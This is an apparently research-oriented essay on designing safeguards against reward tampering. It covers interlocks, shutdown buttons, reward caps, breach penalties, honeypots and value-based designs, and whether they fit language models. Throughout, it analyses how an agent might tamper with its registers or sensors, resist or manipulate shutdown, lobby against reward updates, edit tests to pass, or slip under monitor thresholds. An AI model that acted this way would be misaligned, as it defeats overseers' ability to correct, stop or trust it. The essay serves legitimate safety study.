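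The guide comments that such methods seem only to stall a superintelligence, because while one developer keeps a system under control, someone less careful may build another that overtakes it. Stopping an agent is then much like slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for better solutions. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might still do nearly as much useful work as one that shared its users' goals, or at least help them reach a more stable situation. This is more convincing for an AI that answers questions from inside a sealed computer than for a halted paperclip agent, which does no work.

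Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to relying on restraint. He argues in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* that designers should never put themselves in conflict with an AGI. If the AGI has an off switch, they should first ask how to make it want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard the switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, also calls it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". Both texts compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

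If the designers expect the AI to look for an escape and find none, they have to anticipate every strategy that a possibly superhuman search might consider. Arbital gives the example of a computer that transmits mobile-phone signals by carefully timing its memory accesses. Omohundro (2008) predicts that external constraints on a system's ability to improve itself will lead to an arms race of measures and countermeasures.

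The SI agent avoids part of this because its planning world contains no interlock. Its planner therefore doesn't search for ways around one, and the arms race has no obvious way to start. But the planner still searches for the highest reward it can get, and it keeps finding the gamble on the registers. By Yudkowsky's standard, the design went wrong when that search began, even if the interlock stops every plan the search produces.

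Arbital describes two ways for a shutdown button to satisfy the principle. The AI can want the button to exist and to reflect its operators' decisions, or it can leave the button out of its plans. Holtman's agent is closer to the second, although its model includes the physical button. According to Arbital, designers probably cannot easily keep the button out of an AI's thinking, since the best explanation of the world includes it. Holtman's hand-written planning world avoids this problem, but only for agents built that way.

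Indifference is also a weak protection when an agent can rewrite itself. Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* points out that an AI indifferent to a safety measure in its own code would tend to leave that code out of the next version. The AI would need some positive reason to keep it.

Designers often can't tell whether an agent's goal is wrong. A reward of one point per clip looks correct until a planner finds the registers. A trip wire protects designers who have done their best with the goal and are still mistaken. This weakens another objection to trip wires, which is that they are needed only when the goal is wrong, and designers should then fix the goal instead.

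Yudkowsky's principle allows for safeguards that designers don't expect to need. Arbital gives the example of nuclear plants, which have containment shells though nobody plans for the core to melt down. If an AI tries to escape, its designers should be astonished and should find the assumption that failed. On this view, an interlock is a reasonable fallback if its owners treat each halt as evidence against their design rather than as a routine event.

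A later version of Bostrom's division distinguishes controlling an AI's options from controlling its motives. *Option control*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that limits on options remain very important to examine even if some control of motives is necessary. When an AI's options are limited, its inhibitions don't need to be as robust, because it has less temptation to resist. A locked cabinet might stop the paperclip agent from tampering when a mild aversion alone would not.

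### Reasons to control the button

Much of the work on shutdown is about whether an agent will let people stop it. That is a different question from whether it will tamper with its reward, although the two overlap when the switch is in the same computer as the reward registers.

Soares and colleagues study an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. Its utility comes from an ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and from shutting down if somebody does. The researchers prove that when the agent can change the chance of a press by giving up some utility, it will do so to prevent a press if shutting down after one gives it too little utility, and to cause a press if shutting down gives it too much.

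The paperclip figures show how narrow the safe range can be. Suppose the agent earns 400,000 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. For 4,000 clips it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its options are worth:

| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 200,000 + 0.5c |
| Prevent a press | 0.9 × 396,000 + 0.1c = 356,400 + 0.1c |
| Cause a press | 0.1 × 396,000 + 0.9c = 39,600 + 0.9c |

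The agent prevents the press if c is below 391,000 and causes it if c is above 401,000. As the utility lost by interfering falls towards zero, the safe range shrinks to the single value of 400,000. If a new production line doubled the value of honest work, a c of 400,000 would be far too low. Soares and colleagues suggest setting c equal to the utility available without a press, so that the agent is indifferent to the button, but they found no design that meets all their requirements.

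This approach would replace Holtman's device of leaving the interlock out of the planning world, but not the threshold. Before anyone presses the button, the agent still pursues its ordinary goal, and a goal measured in register values still gives it a reason to take the gamble. The paper also requires the agent to build only helpers that also obey shutdown commands, a requirement the interlock lacks. It further requires the agent to repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, which the SI agent has no incentive to do.

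In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers. Roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the state it prefers. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. An agent patient enough to be useful will also make sacrifices now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

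If a planner models its own stop button, greater patience gives it more reason to prevent the button from being pressed. Suppose the overseers will press it in 100 steps. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as 146,400 clips now to prevent that. With a factor of 0.9 it would give up about one clip, and with 0.999 about 3.6 million. The agent with a factor of 0.9 is easy to stop, but it would manage a factory poorly. It would refuse to give up one step's output for a machine that raised production by 10% forever after, while the agent with a factor of 0.99 would accept the trade.

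Each theorem depends on stated conditions, so a designer who wants an agent to leave its button alone has to find a condition that the agent can safely break. Thornley's set-up assumes that the agent expects a press to shut it down. The SI agent does not meet this condition, because it plans as if a press would not change what it can do next.

### Training an agent not to care when it stops

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, ending when it shuts down. Such an agent prefers a 100-step life with more clips to a 100-step life with fewer, but it has no preference between a 100-step life and a 1,000-step life, however many clips either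 contains.

Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing at random. He compares this to someone who picks randomly between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. These choices are ordinary, but no single number per flavor can represent them. Preferences like these avoid the tipping point at 400,000, because making one life slightly better doesn't create a preference for its length.

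Together with some further conditions, this produces an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. Suppose again that disconnecting the stop button means making 4,000 fewer clips. In a 100-step life, leaving the button alone is worth 253,600 and disconnecting it is worth 249,600. The loss is also 4,000 in a 1,000-step life, or in a life of any other length, so the agent leaves the button alone. An ordinary planner would disconnect it to get the long life instead of the short one.

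To train this behavior, designers give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and keep it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. It can then vary the length only by choosing at random. Thornley reports that the method worked well on some simple reinforcement learning agents, but this does not show that it would work on an agent able to run a factory.

Thornley calls the proposal a third line of defense, for use if designers fail to make an agent do what people want and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. It should keep even a misaligned paperclip maker shutdownable. Used alongside the interlock, it could serve the same purpose as the counterfactual planning world in trained agents that have no separate planner to edit. But it doesn't make the agent unwilling to tamper. For any given lifespan, writing 10^10000 into the registers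 gives a higher count than making clips, so an agent that values the register count would still gamble and then let people switch it off, and something else would have to stop the gamble.

### Agents whose goal is to stop

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People make it useful by putting barriers between it and shutdown, then removing them once it has done its work. For instance, if they fear it might learn to hack, they can keep its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. An agent that learns to break the lock then shuts itself down instead of using the skill on anyone else.

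For the paperclip agent, the button could go inside the register cabinet, and any agent able to get in would press it. This would replace the threshold with a test of a particular ability, so designers would not need to know the value of honest work or recalculate a limit whenever they changed the reward. But unlike with the interlock, they would have to predict which abilities were dangerous and, for each one, place a button where an agent with that ability could reach it.

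Goldstein and Robinson concede that training might also give the agent the wrong motive, teaching it to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. The agent would then have a reason to stop the button from shutting it down, so that it could keep pressing, which would be wireheading with a different signal.

Soares and colleagues rejected agents with a strong desire for shutdown because they might manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that successful manipulation only ends with the agent switched off. A commenter on their draft objected that an agent that cannot reach its button may do something terrible to make people press it. Threatening to switch off an ordinary paperclip maker would deter it, but the same threat would offer this agent what it wants. Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving such an agent two kinds of shutdown, one that it seeks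 and one that it avoids, so that people can threaten it with the second.

Conitzer's version adds a second objective, so the agent tries first to shut down and, if it fails, to be helpful. It runs in a weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment) inside a stronger one, with an off switch between them. An agent that can break out of the weak sandbox therefore reaches the switch before the outside world. Conitzer describes this as a trip wire that the AI wants to succeed, combining control of capability with control of motivation. He suggests adding it to other safety measures, so it could be used with a threshold on planned utility. The agent might waste effort trying to get out, and people might come to depend on it before it succeeds in shutting down.

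Such a goal would also have to survive repeated copying and retraining. Another commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft argued that any model that lost the goal of shutting down would have a strong evolutionary advantage, even if nobody deliberately removed that goal. The versions that shut down would drop out, and people would copy the ones still running.

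## What would make tampering unattractive to the planner?

An agent that seeks shutdown, or does not care when it stops, can still value the number in its registers more than paperclips. To make it unwilling to tamper, designers have to change how the planner scores tampering plans. Holtman first adjusts the reward function so that tampering gains the agent less reward and loses it more. Other proposals change which reward function the planner applies to the future, or what that function measures.

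### A ceiling on reward

So far, the paperclip agent's reward has been whatever number its registers hold. Holtman replaces this with

R = min(M, signal),

where M is his high estimate of 5,000 clips a step. No plan can then be worth more than

B = 5,000 / (1 − 0.99) = 500,000.

The agent can still write 10^10000 into the registers, but the planner counts it as 5,000. If the attempt has a 1% chance of success and otherwise ruins the factory, the planner now values the attempt at about 5,000 in total, compared with 400,000 for honest work.

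The cap lowers the benefit of tampering but not the amount of production the agent gives up while tampering. Suppose tampering is certain to work but stops production for n steps. The plan is worth 0.99ⁿ × 500,000, which falls below the 400,000 from making clips once n reaches 23. An agent that needed that long to cross the factory and open the register cabinet would make clips instead. Holtman expects the cap to be enough by itself in some cases. It is not enough against quick tampering, because an agent that loses only one step if it fails will try even with a 4% chance of success.

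A lower cap deters more tampering but also discourages honest improvement. With the cap M at 4,100, losing three steps to tampering would make it worse than honest work, but the agent would have no reason to look for a way to make 4,200 clips. Holtman's 2020 design set the cap at twice the output expected over the next few months. For the paperclip agent that is 8,000, and the agent would have to lose 69 steps to tampering before honest work was better.

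Any fixed cap also becomes outdated. If a wire shortage cut honest output to 1,000 clips a step, a cap of 5,000 would let the agent multiply its reward by five by tampering. Holtman would let people update M while the agent runs.

A cap does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no mess, because the robot earns the ordinary reward for a clean office and never needs to exceed the cap. The paperclip agent could similarly show its sensor a film of clips coming off the line. Holtman (2020) concedes that an agent may be able to stage such scenes, and relies on people to notice and correct the reward function.

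### How the cap can disable the interlock

With the cap in place, planned utility can't exceed 500,000, so the interlock can never trip if U_max is 500,000 or more. That rules out the thresholds of 520,000 and 620,000, which looked sensible for avoiding false halts. The mistake would be hard to notice, because a working interlock also doesn't trip when it has no reason to.

Even if the threshold is below 500,000, the interlock gives much less warning of real growth in the agent's power with the cap than without it. Suppose the threshold is 450,000 and output will rise tenfold on a fixed date. Without the cap, the interlock halts the agent 425 steps before the rise. The cap makes the planner count the future output as 5,000 clips a step instead of 40,000, so the interlock halts the agent only 68 steps before the rise.

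Designers could calculate planned utility twice, with the cap for choosing actions and without it for the interlock. The interlock would need a separate search for the best uncapped plan. Rescoring the capped planner's chosen plan would not be enough, because that planner scores writing 5,000 and writing 10^10000 into the registers equally, so its plan may not exceed 5,000 clips a step.

But the uncapped search would find the gamble on the registers as soon as the model contained it. The interlock would then halt the factory even if the capped planner would have kept making clips. The designers therefore have to choose between an interlock that warns late of growing power and one that may halt an agent with no motive to tamper.

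### Penalties for entering a protected space

Holtman's next measure makes tampering cost more. Sensors like those in burglar alarms monitor two safety zones, one around the clip sensor and one around the computer. Any object that enters a zone changes a breach signal from 0 to 1. In the 2020 design, the zone is five meters of mostly empty space around the computer, and the sensors are mounted on the computer itself. The reward function becomes

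R = min(M, signal) − β × B × breach.

If β is above 1, the penalty for being detected for a single step is larger than anything the agent could gain by tampering. The penalty has to be this large because an agent that reaches the registers may control the breach signal from then on.

Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of getting in undetected. With β = 200, the expected penalty is

0.01 × 200 × 500,000 = 1,000,000,

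or 2B, and tampering can earn at most B. The paperclip agent has even less to gain, because it already expects 400,000 from honest work. Even if tampering took one step and was certain to raise the count to 5,000, it would gain only 95,000. At β = 200, a detection chance of about 0.1% would be enough to deter it.

Making β very large for safety has side effects. Suppose an animal or a burglar has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a zone in each step. At β = 200, the agent would lose an expected 100 points a step, so it would give up as many as 100 clips a step to prevent such intrusions. At β = 20,000, the expected loss is 10,000 points a step, and the agent would stop making clips altogether if guarding the zones required it. Holtman considers such defenses wasteful and possibly dangerous to bystanders.

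A large β also lowers the planned utility that the interlock checks. At β = 20,000, the possibility of intruders lowers the value of ordinary production from 400,000 to −600,000. A threshold of 450,000 is then more than a million above the value of ordinary production, so the agent could become much more powerful without tripping the interlock. Designers have to recalculate the threshold whenever they change β.

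The zones do not cover the cable between the clip sensor and the computer. Holtman would protect it with regular, strongly encrypted signals that would take astronomical resources to fake. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses.

The breach penalty can work without physically keeping the agent out, but only if the agent predicts that it might be caught. Holtman's robot with pink polka dots entered the building because the model underestimated that chance. If designers can interpret the planning world, they can check the predicted positions of objects for intrusions, or add an imaginary barrier around the modeled computer, which saves the cost of a real one. The position check can still miss an intrusion if the model predicts the wrong positions.

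### A honeypot button

A very capable agent might fool the zone sensors in some easy way that their designers overlooked. Holtman's honeypot is a button in a third safety zone. Pressing it gives a reward of H, which is more than B. The penalty for being detected in this zone is larger than H but smaller than the penalty in the other two zones.

An agent that has learned to fool the sensors should try the button first. Pressing it in the real world triggers another interlock, which the agent has no motive to disable beforehand because the planning world doesn't contain it.

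Suppose the agent is certain to fool the sensors, the button pays once, and pressing it and tampering with the registers each take one step. The two possible orders are worth:

- **Press, then tamper:** H + 0.99²B
- **Tamper, then press:** 0.99H + 0.99B

Pressing the button first is worth 0.01 × (H − 0.99B) more than tampering first, which is positive whenever H exceeds B. If H is 600,000, the difference is only 1,050, about a quarter of one step's output. Because the difference is so small, the button must be about as easy to reach as the registers. If pressing took two steps and tampering took one, the agent would tamper first unless H exceeded 995,000.

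The original interlock would usually trip before the agent pressed the button. If the agent is certain the press will succeed, pressing the button and then working honestly is worth 600,000 + 396,000 = 996,000, so a threshold of 450,000 stops the agent as soon as it finds the plan. The agent halts safely either way, but the overseers learn from a press that the sensors have a weakness. They couldn't conclude this from a halt on planned utility alone, since it could have several causes.

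The cap can help to separate those causes. Clip rewards can't add up to more than 500,000, so a higher reading must come from a plan that uses the button. A U_max of 500,000 would be useless with the cap alone, but with the honeypot in place it would detect plans to use the button. It would not warn of ordinary growth in power.

Holtman also suggests adding up the predicted probabilities of a breach or a button press between 50 and 500 steps ahead. If the total is too high, the system could alert the overseers or shut the agent down. The total would indicate what kind of plan the agent had found, before the agent carried it out.

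### A terminal for changing the reward

People are unlikely to get M, β, H and the rest of the reward function right the first time, so Holtman gives some of his agents an input terminal for replacing the reward function. People could also use it to load an emergency-stop function prepared in advance. But the terminal gives the agent another way to tamper.

In the naive design, the planner predicts which reward function the terminal will hold in each future step and uses it to score that step. Holtman compares an action that makes 10 clips and leaves the terminal alone with one that makes no clips but enters a new function that always returns 10^10000. The agent enters the new function because doing so loses 10 points now but earns 10^10000 in the next step.

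With more actions available, the agent has a strong incentive to seize the terminal and remove anybody in its way. Even a 1% chance of succeeding would be enough. A cap in the current reward function would not help, because the agent could replace that function with one that has no cap.

Holtman's safer design uses the same terminal but changes the planning world. In his diagram, arrows show which terminal signal determines each reward, and he reroutes them so that the reward function currently in the terminal scores every future step. The model can still predict that the agent can enter a new function, but doing so no longer changes how future steps are scored. For the paperclip agent, entering one loses a step's production and gains nothing, so it is worth 396,000, compared with 400,000 for not tampering.

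People can still update the reward function in the real world. After an update, the next planning world uses the new function throughout. The agent doesn't resist the change beforehand, because its plans assume the current function will never be replaced.

In a 2020 paper, Holtman tests this behavior in a car factory like the one in his sub-agent simulations. People plan to replace the agent's reward function, which favors petrol cars, after six steps. The agent can lobby for a delay by giving up a tenth of a step's output.

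An ordinary agent lobbied at every setting where lobbying had any effect, and when lobbying was effective enough, the update never happened. The agent with Holtman's safety layer never lobbied. The layer uses his earlier balancing term, but Holtman says the agent chooses exactly the same actions as it would under the rerouted design.

Treating the current reward function as permanent has disadvantages. The agent might dismantle equipment that the next reward function will need. The people in the planning world also have a terminal that doesn't work, and in one simulation they attacked the agent. The agent could also still use the terminal's parts as scrap, because the design doesn't protect them.

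The design removes the planner's motive to replace its utility function, but the current function still reads the registers, so a false count of 5,000 would yield as much utility as before.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and his colleagues examine the same principle, which they call current-reward-function optimization. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for a program that can rewrite all of its own code. The agent judges every future it simulates by its current reward function, so a future doesn't become more attractive because a different function would return a higher number there.

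In one example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid of tiles. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. A user on one tile corrects the function when the agent passes. Two other tiles let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. An ordinary reward maximizer makes both valuable, then collects both.

An agent that uses its current function avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks if it anticipates that a new function would change its later actions. If it instead plans as though the current function will guide all its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the other two tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds. Holtman's safer terminal agent plans this way. These results are deductions about optimal agents, not observations of trained ones.

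Neither approach suits every purpose. The first agent protects its reward function from accidents but also resists its users' corrections, while the second accepts corrections but has no reason to protect the function from damage.

The second agent has no motive to tamper with its reward function if the function doesn't directly affect the outside world and scores only what happens there. But the function could directly affect the outside world if other people or machines can read it. The agent might then rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

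### Treating reward as evidence

Judging plans by the agent's current utility function doesn't help when that function receives false information. Everitt and Hutter (2016) address this in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* by having the agent treat reward as evidence about a goal it doesn't fully know.

Treating reward as evidence about the goal is not enough to make tampering unattractive, because the agent could choose its own evidence. In a chess example, the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without further restrictions, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at +1. It then takes the false reward as proof that losing was the goal, so it values the result at 1.

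Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two predictions. One is the reward the agent expects to observe in a state. The other is the reward it would expect there from an honest judge, given its current beliefs about the goal. The agent may take an action only if

P(observed reward = r | s) = P(honest reward = r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that might follow.

Suppose the paperclip agent plans to make its sensor always read 5,000. It is then certain that it will observe 5,000, but it may think there is only a 1% chance that an honest judge would award that much. The rule forbids the plan because the two predictions differ. Designers don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor, or find the agent's belief about whether it has tampered with one.

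Under this rule, the agent cannot expect its choice of action to shift its beliefs toward an easier goal, although it can still learn from the reward it receives. The value of a permitted action a becomes

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s),

summed over possible states s and possible goals u. The observed reward has dropped out. In the chess example, losing is now worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

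Tampering that passes this rule's test gains the agent nothing, so the rule doesn't steer the agent toward milder tampering the way a filter on planned utility does. But the proof requires the two predictions to match exactly, and the paper leaves open how well approximate agreement would work. If designers allowed a small difference, an agent might again gain from slightly distorting its sensor.

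Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: working normally, reversing the reward, always reporting −3, or always reporting +3. There were ten possible goals, and the agent could move to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor fixed at +3. The restricted agent worked out the probabilities of the goals from two states known to be free of tampering. Under most settings, the rule allowed it to choose only states with a working sensor.

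Everitt and Hutter's experiment used a small, known set of possible goals, and their theory covers only one action followed by one reward. They leave longer sequences to later work. They prove that the agent has no incentive to wirehead, but it may still do so by accident, and somebody else may tamper with its reward.

### Scoring the modeled paperclips

Hibbard's model-based utility, which scores the agent's learned model of the world, takes the reward signal out of the calculation altogether. If h is the history of observations and actions, and z a possible history of the modeled environment, then

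u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z).

For the paperclip agent, u(h, z) could be the number of clips made in the latest step of z. Suppose the agent makes its sensor count every clip twice. The registers show 8,000, but the model includes the interference and still contains 4,000 new clips, so the agent gains no utility. Hibbard stresses the role of actions here, because an agent that scored only its observations could not take into account that it had distorted them.

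Designers have the difficult task of defining a paperclip before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests supplying descriptions, images or other specifications for the agent to match to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A loose match could be worse, since the agent might fill the factory with pictures of paperclips.

Holtman's agent calculates utility from register values so that its model can be almost a black box, but this also gives the agent a reason to tamper with the sensor. Hibbard's agent avoids this incentive only if its designers can identify paperclips in its model.

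Everitt and his colleagues also found that an agent might resist retraining if it anticipated that retraining could change how its model represents beliefs. For example, the model might represent 90% confidence in one possibility over another as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then reward the opposite behavior. An agent that planned as though its current model would guide all its later actions would not have this reason to resist.

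One proposal is to score the agent's beliefs, which can remove the incentive to tamper with sensors if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. Combining this with current-reward-function optimization is meant to leave the agent no reason to tamper with either the reward function or its input.

Hibbard's second paper addresses a similar problem in an agent that serves people according to their values, which could raise its score by making those values easier to satisfy. Hibbard proposes that the agent use the values people held when it was created, so that changing them later would not raise the score. The agent would also count only the people alive at that time, which removes any reason to create people who are easily pleased.

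These designs change what Holtman's interlock detects. If the planner scores plans by the number of clips its model predicts, U_p stays at 400,000 when the agent discovers the registers, and the agent keeps working. The overseers would then need another way to learn that the registers were exposed. A reading above the threshold would suggest a real gain in power or an error in the model. The planner would still favor plans whose output the model overestimates.

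| Measure | What no longer pays | What it requires | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward cap | Writing numbers above M | A suitable M, kept up to date | Quick tampering up to M; fake scenes |
| Breach penalty | Entering a zone with a real risk of detection | Working sensors and accurate predictions | Fooled sensors; excessive defenses |
| Honeypot | Tampering before pressing the button | A button as easy to reach as the registers | Tampering that needs no entry to a zone |
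| Current reward function | Replacing the reward function | A function that affects nothing outside the agent | Sensor tampering; use of the terminal for parts |
| Value reinforcement learning | Distorting the evidence about the goal | Matching predictions and some known honest states | Accidents; long sequences of actions |
| Model-based utility | Falsifying observations | A model in which designers can identify the goal | Model errors; damage as a side effect |

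## Can such limits be applied to the systems trained today?

Holtman's interlock requires an agent whose planner compares plans by their expected reward, and the interlock must have access to the best plan's expected reward. Model-based reinforcement learners, which plan with a learned model as the paperclip agent does, can meet both conditions. A deployed language model meets neither, even if it writes out a plan before it acts. Developers now build their most capable agents from language models, so the interlock cannot be applied to them in its current form.

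### Planners with a readable value

The interlock could be added to the software Aslanides used for his wireheading gridworld, because the agent there chooses between options by estimating their value. A designer could compare the highest estimate with a threshold set slightly above the most the reward dispenser can give. The agent should then halt when the tile that modifies its sensors first comes within its planning range, before it has moved toward the tile.

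Nobody appears to have published such a test, in this gridworld or any other system. The case for the interlock therefore rests on Holtman's specification and arguments about what a planner would do. Even a small experiment could show whether an imperfect learned model raises the planned utility reading early enough, and how many false halts it causes.

Larger planners have a problem that would not show up in the gridworld. Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation, so a planner may simulate a few steps and then add a learned estimate of everything that follows. That estimate comes from past experience, which may contain no tampering. Suppose the paperclip agent simulates ten steps and assumes that any state it reaches will be worth the usual 400,000. It finds a reliable way to fill its registers, which hold at most 5,000, at the cost of one step's production. Its estimate for this plan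 is

5,000 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99¹⁰ × 400,000 ≈ 404,600.

With unlimited foresight, the agent would value the same plan at 495,000, and a threshold of 450,000 would stop it. When the agent values the plan at 404,600, it still prefers tampering to honest work, but the value is below the threshold, so the interlock doesn't stop it. A plan to write 10^19 into larger registers would trip the interlock in either case.

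Holtman also describes an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps and ignores everything after them, so it never starts a project whose rewards come later. With a limit of ten steps, honest work is worth about 38,200, and a threshold with the same margin as before would be about 43,000. The tampering plan is worth 42,800, so it falls below the threshold here too and the interlock doesn't stop the agent.

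### Value estimates in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and it can do this without calculating how much reward will follow. Some training methods do estimate this reward. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, a second network called the critic uses the text so far to predict the reward that the response will earn. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO alongside two other common methods, GRPO and DPO, which train no separate critic. A model trained with PPO can generate text without its critic, so the estimate may exist only during training.

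A developer could keep the critic running after deployment, but its output would not be U_p. The critic predicts what the model will earn on average if it carries on as it usually does, not what its best plan would earn. Suppose a coding model earns 1 for passing a set of tests, and its honest attempts pass 60% of the time. It could also edit the tests, which always works, and it does so in 5% of its attempts. An accurate critic would predict

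0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.62.

The best plan, editing the tests, is worth 1. Honest work is worth 0.6, so a threshold 12.5% higher would be 0.675. That threshold would catch the plan to edit the tests, but it would miss any value below 0.675.

The model itself may also contain something like a value estimate. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked about as well when it was given fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer. They then set the most important 1% to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations made almost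 no difference. They call this evidence preliminary.

The probe's predictions were only moderately accurate before the model began to answer. They were better at the end of the response, but by then it would be too late for an interlock to prevent anything. Even a perfect probe of this kind would give a number between 0 and 1, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. An easy task that the model solves honestly 98% of the time has a higher value than a hard task on which tampering works 90% of the time. To notice the tampering, overseers would have to know that an honest attempt at the hard task had, say, a 10% chance of success. They would need a separate value for honest work on every task a general-purpose model does, rather than the single value needed for the paperclip factory.

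Some systems have a closer counterpart to U_p. They generate several answers, score each one with a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people will prefer) and return the one with the top score. A developer could compare that score with a limit before releasing the answer, but it covers only that answer, not a sum of future rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research on this kind of optimization after training, in which true performance improves at first as the optimization gets stronger, then declines. The researchers propose an algorithm that locates a "hacking threshold". This threshold limits how far the system optimizes the score, but the system still returns an answer.

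### Other thresholds on learning agents

Engineers have put an interlock on a real reinforcement learning agent. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025) describes an agent that adjusted a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. The interlock trips if beam phase readings become invalid, beam losses pass a set limit, or the extracted current strays more than 20% from its normal value. The agent first returns to its last valid action, with a small change so that it does not keep returning to the same point. If the beam has not recovered within the allowed time, a second interlock halts the agent and puts the machine into a safe mode until the current has been stable for at least 40 seconds.

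This interlock reacts to measurements, so it trips only after a fault has begun. That is acceptable when a beam drifts out of range, because the engineers can measure the danger directly. The interlock would be less useful against an agent that had learned to tamper with the current sensor, since the false reading could stay within 20% of normal while the actual current moved outside that range.

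*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a theoretical design that uses a threshold on predicted value, but acts when the value falls. Although the agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, it starts with a prior belief that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. Whenever the predicted value of its best policy drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a human operator.

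The value here is a discounted average, so it can never exceed 1. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that every reward from now on will be −L, the value is at most

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q.

This falls to −1 when q reaches 2 / (L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

The agent plans as though the mentor will never take over, much as the SI agent plans as though it had no interlocks. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough for a given event, the optimizing part of the agent will never cause that event unless a mentor has caused it before. The proof covers any event that a sufficiently short computer program can detect. Opening the register cabinet could be such an event, and the protection would not depend on how much reward the agent expected to find inside. The design could therefore prevent modest tampering that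 a ceiling on planned utility misses.

This limit would also prevent useful actions that no mentor has tried. The agent is a variant of AIXI that no computer can run exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be unable to stop. Holtman's interlock has the same weakness.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

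An agent that plans by maximizing a reward function aims at reward because its designers programmed it to. In systems trained with reward, the reward changes the network during training, but the resulting network may pursue something other than reward. If it does, an interlock with a threshold on predicted reward would monitor a quantity that has no influence on what the agent does.

Several researchers expect capable agents to pursue the reward itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues for this view. Ebtekar and Cohen cite it among works arguing that a sufficiently capable reward maximizer would wirehead, exploit its reward in harmful ways, or seek power over future outcomes.

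Turner disputed the premise in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to recognize trash and pick it up. The result could be a robot that seeks out trash and has no interest in the reward number. If he is right, a trained paperclip agent might understand exactly how to write 10^10000 into its registers and still not do it, because nothing in its training had strengthened an interest in register values.

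Replies to Turner mostly concern how far his claim extends. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal above all else, but favors a narrower version of the claim. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of this disagreement comes from using one name for different kinds of system. Holtman's SI agent uses its reward function every time it plans, while a language model that no longer receives reward after training does not. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a model has come to care about reward.

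By 2025, language models were exploiting flaws in their tests often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that his essay was not about models gaming a specification. A model that edits a test so that its program passes may be optimizing for a passing test rather than for the reward that follows.

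A commenter on that reply took a position in between. The commenter thought that in certain coding contexts, OpenAI's o3 model tried to "solve the task", but treated the task as something closer to the reward than to what people intended, so tampering with test code counted as solving it. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, but thought that if the trend continued, reinforcement learning would become unsafe for much the same reasons as if models pursued reward alone.

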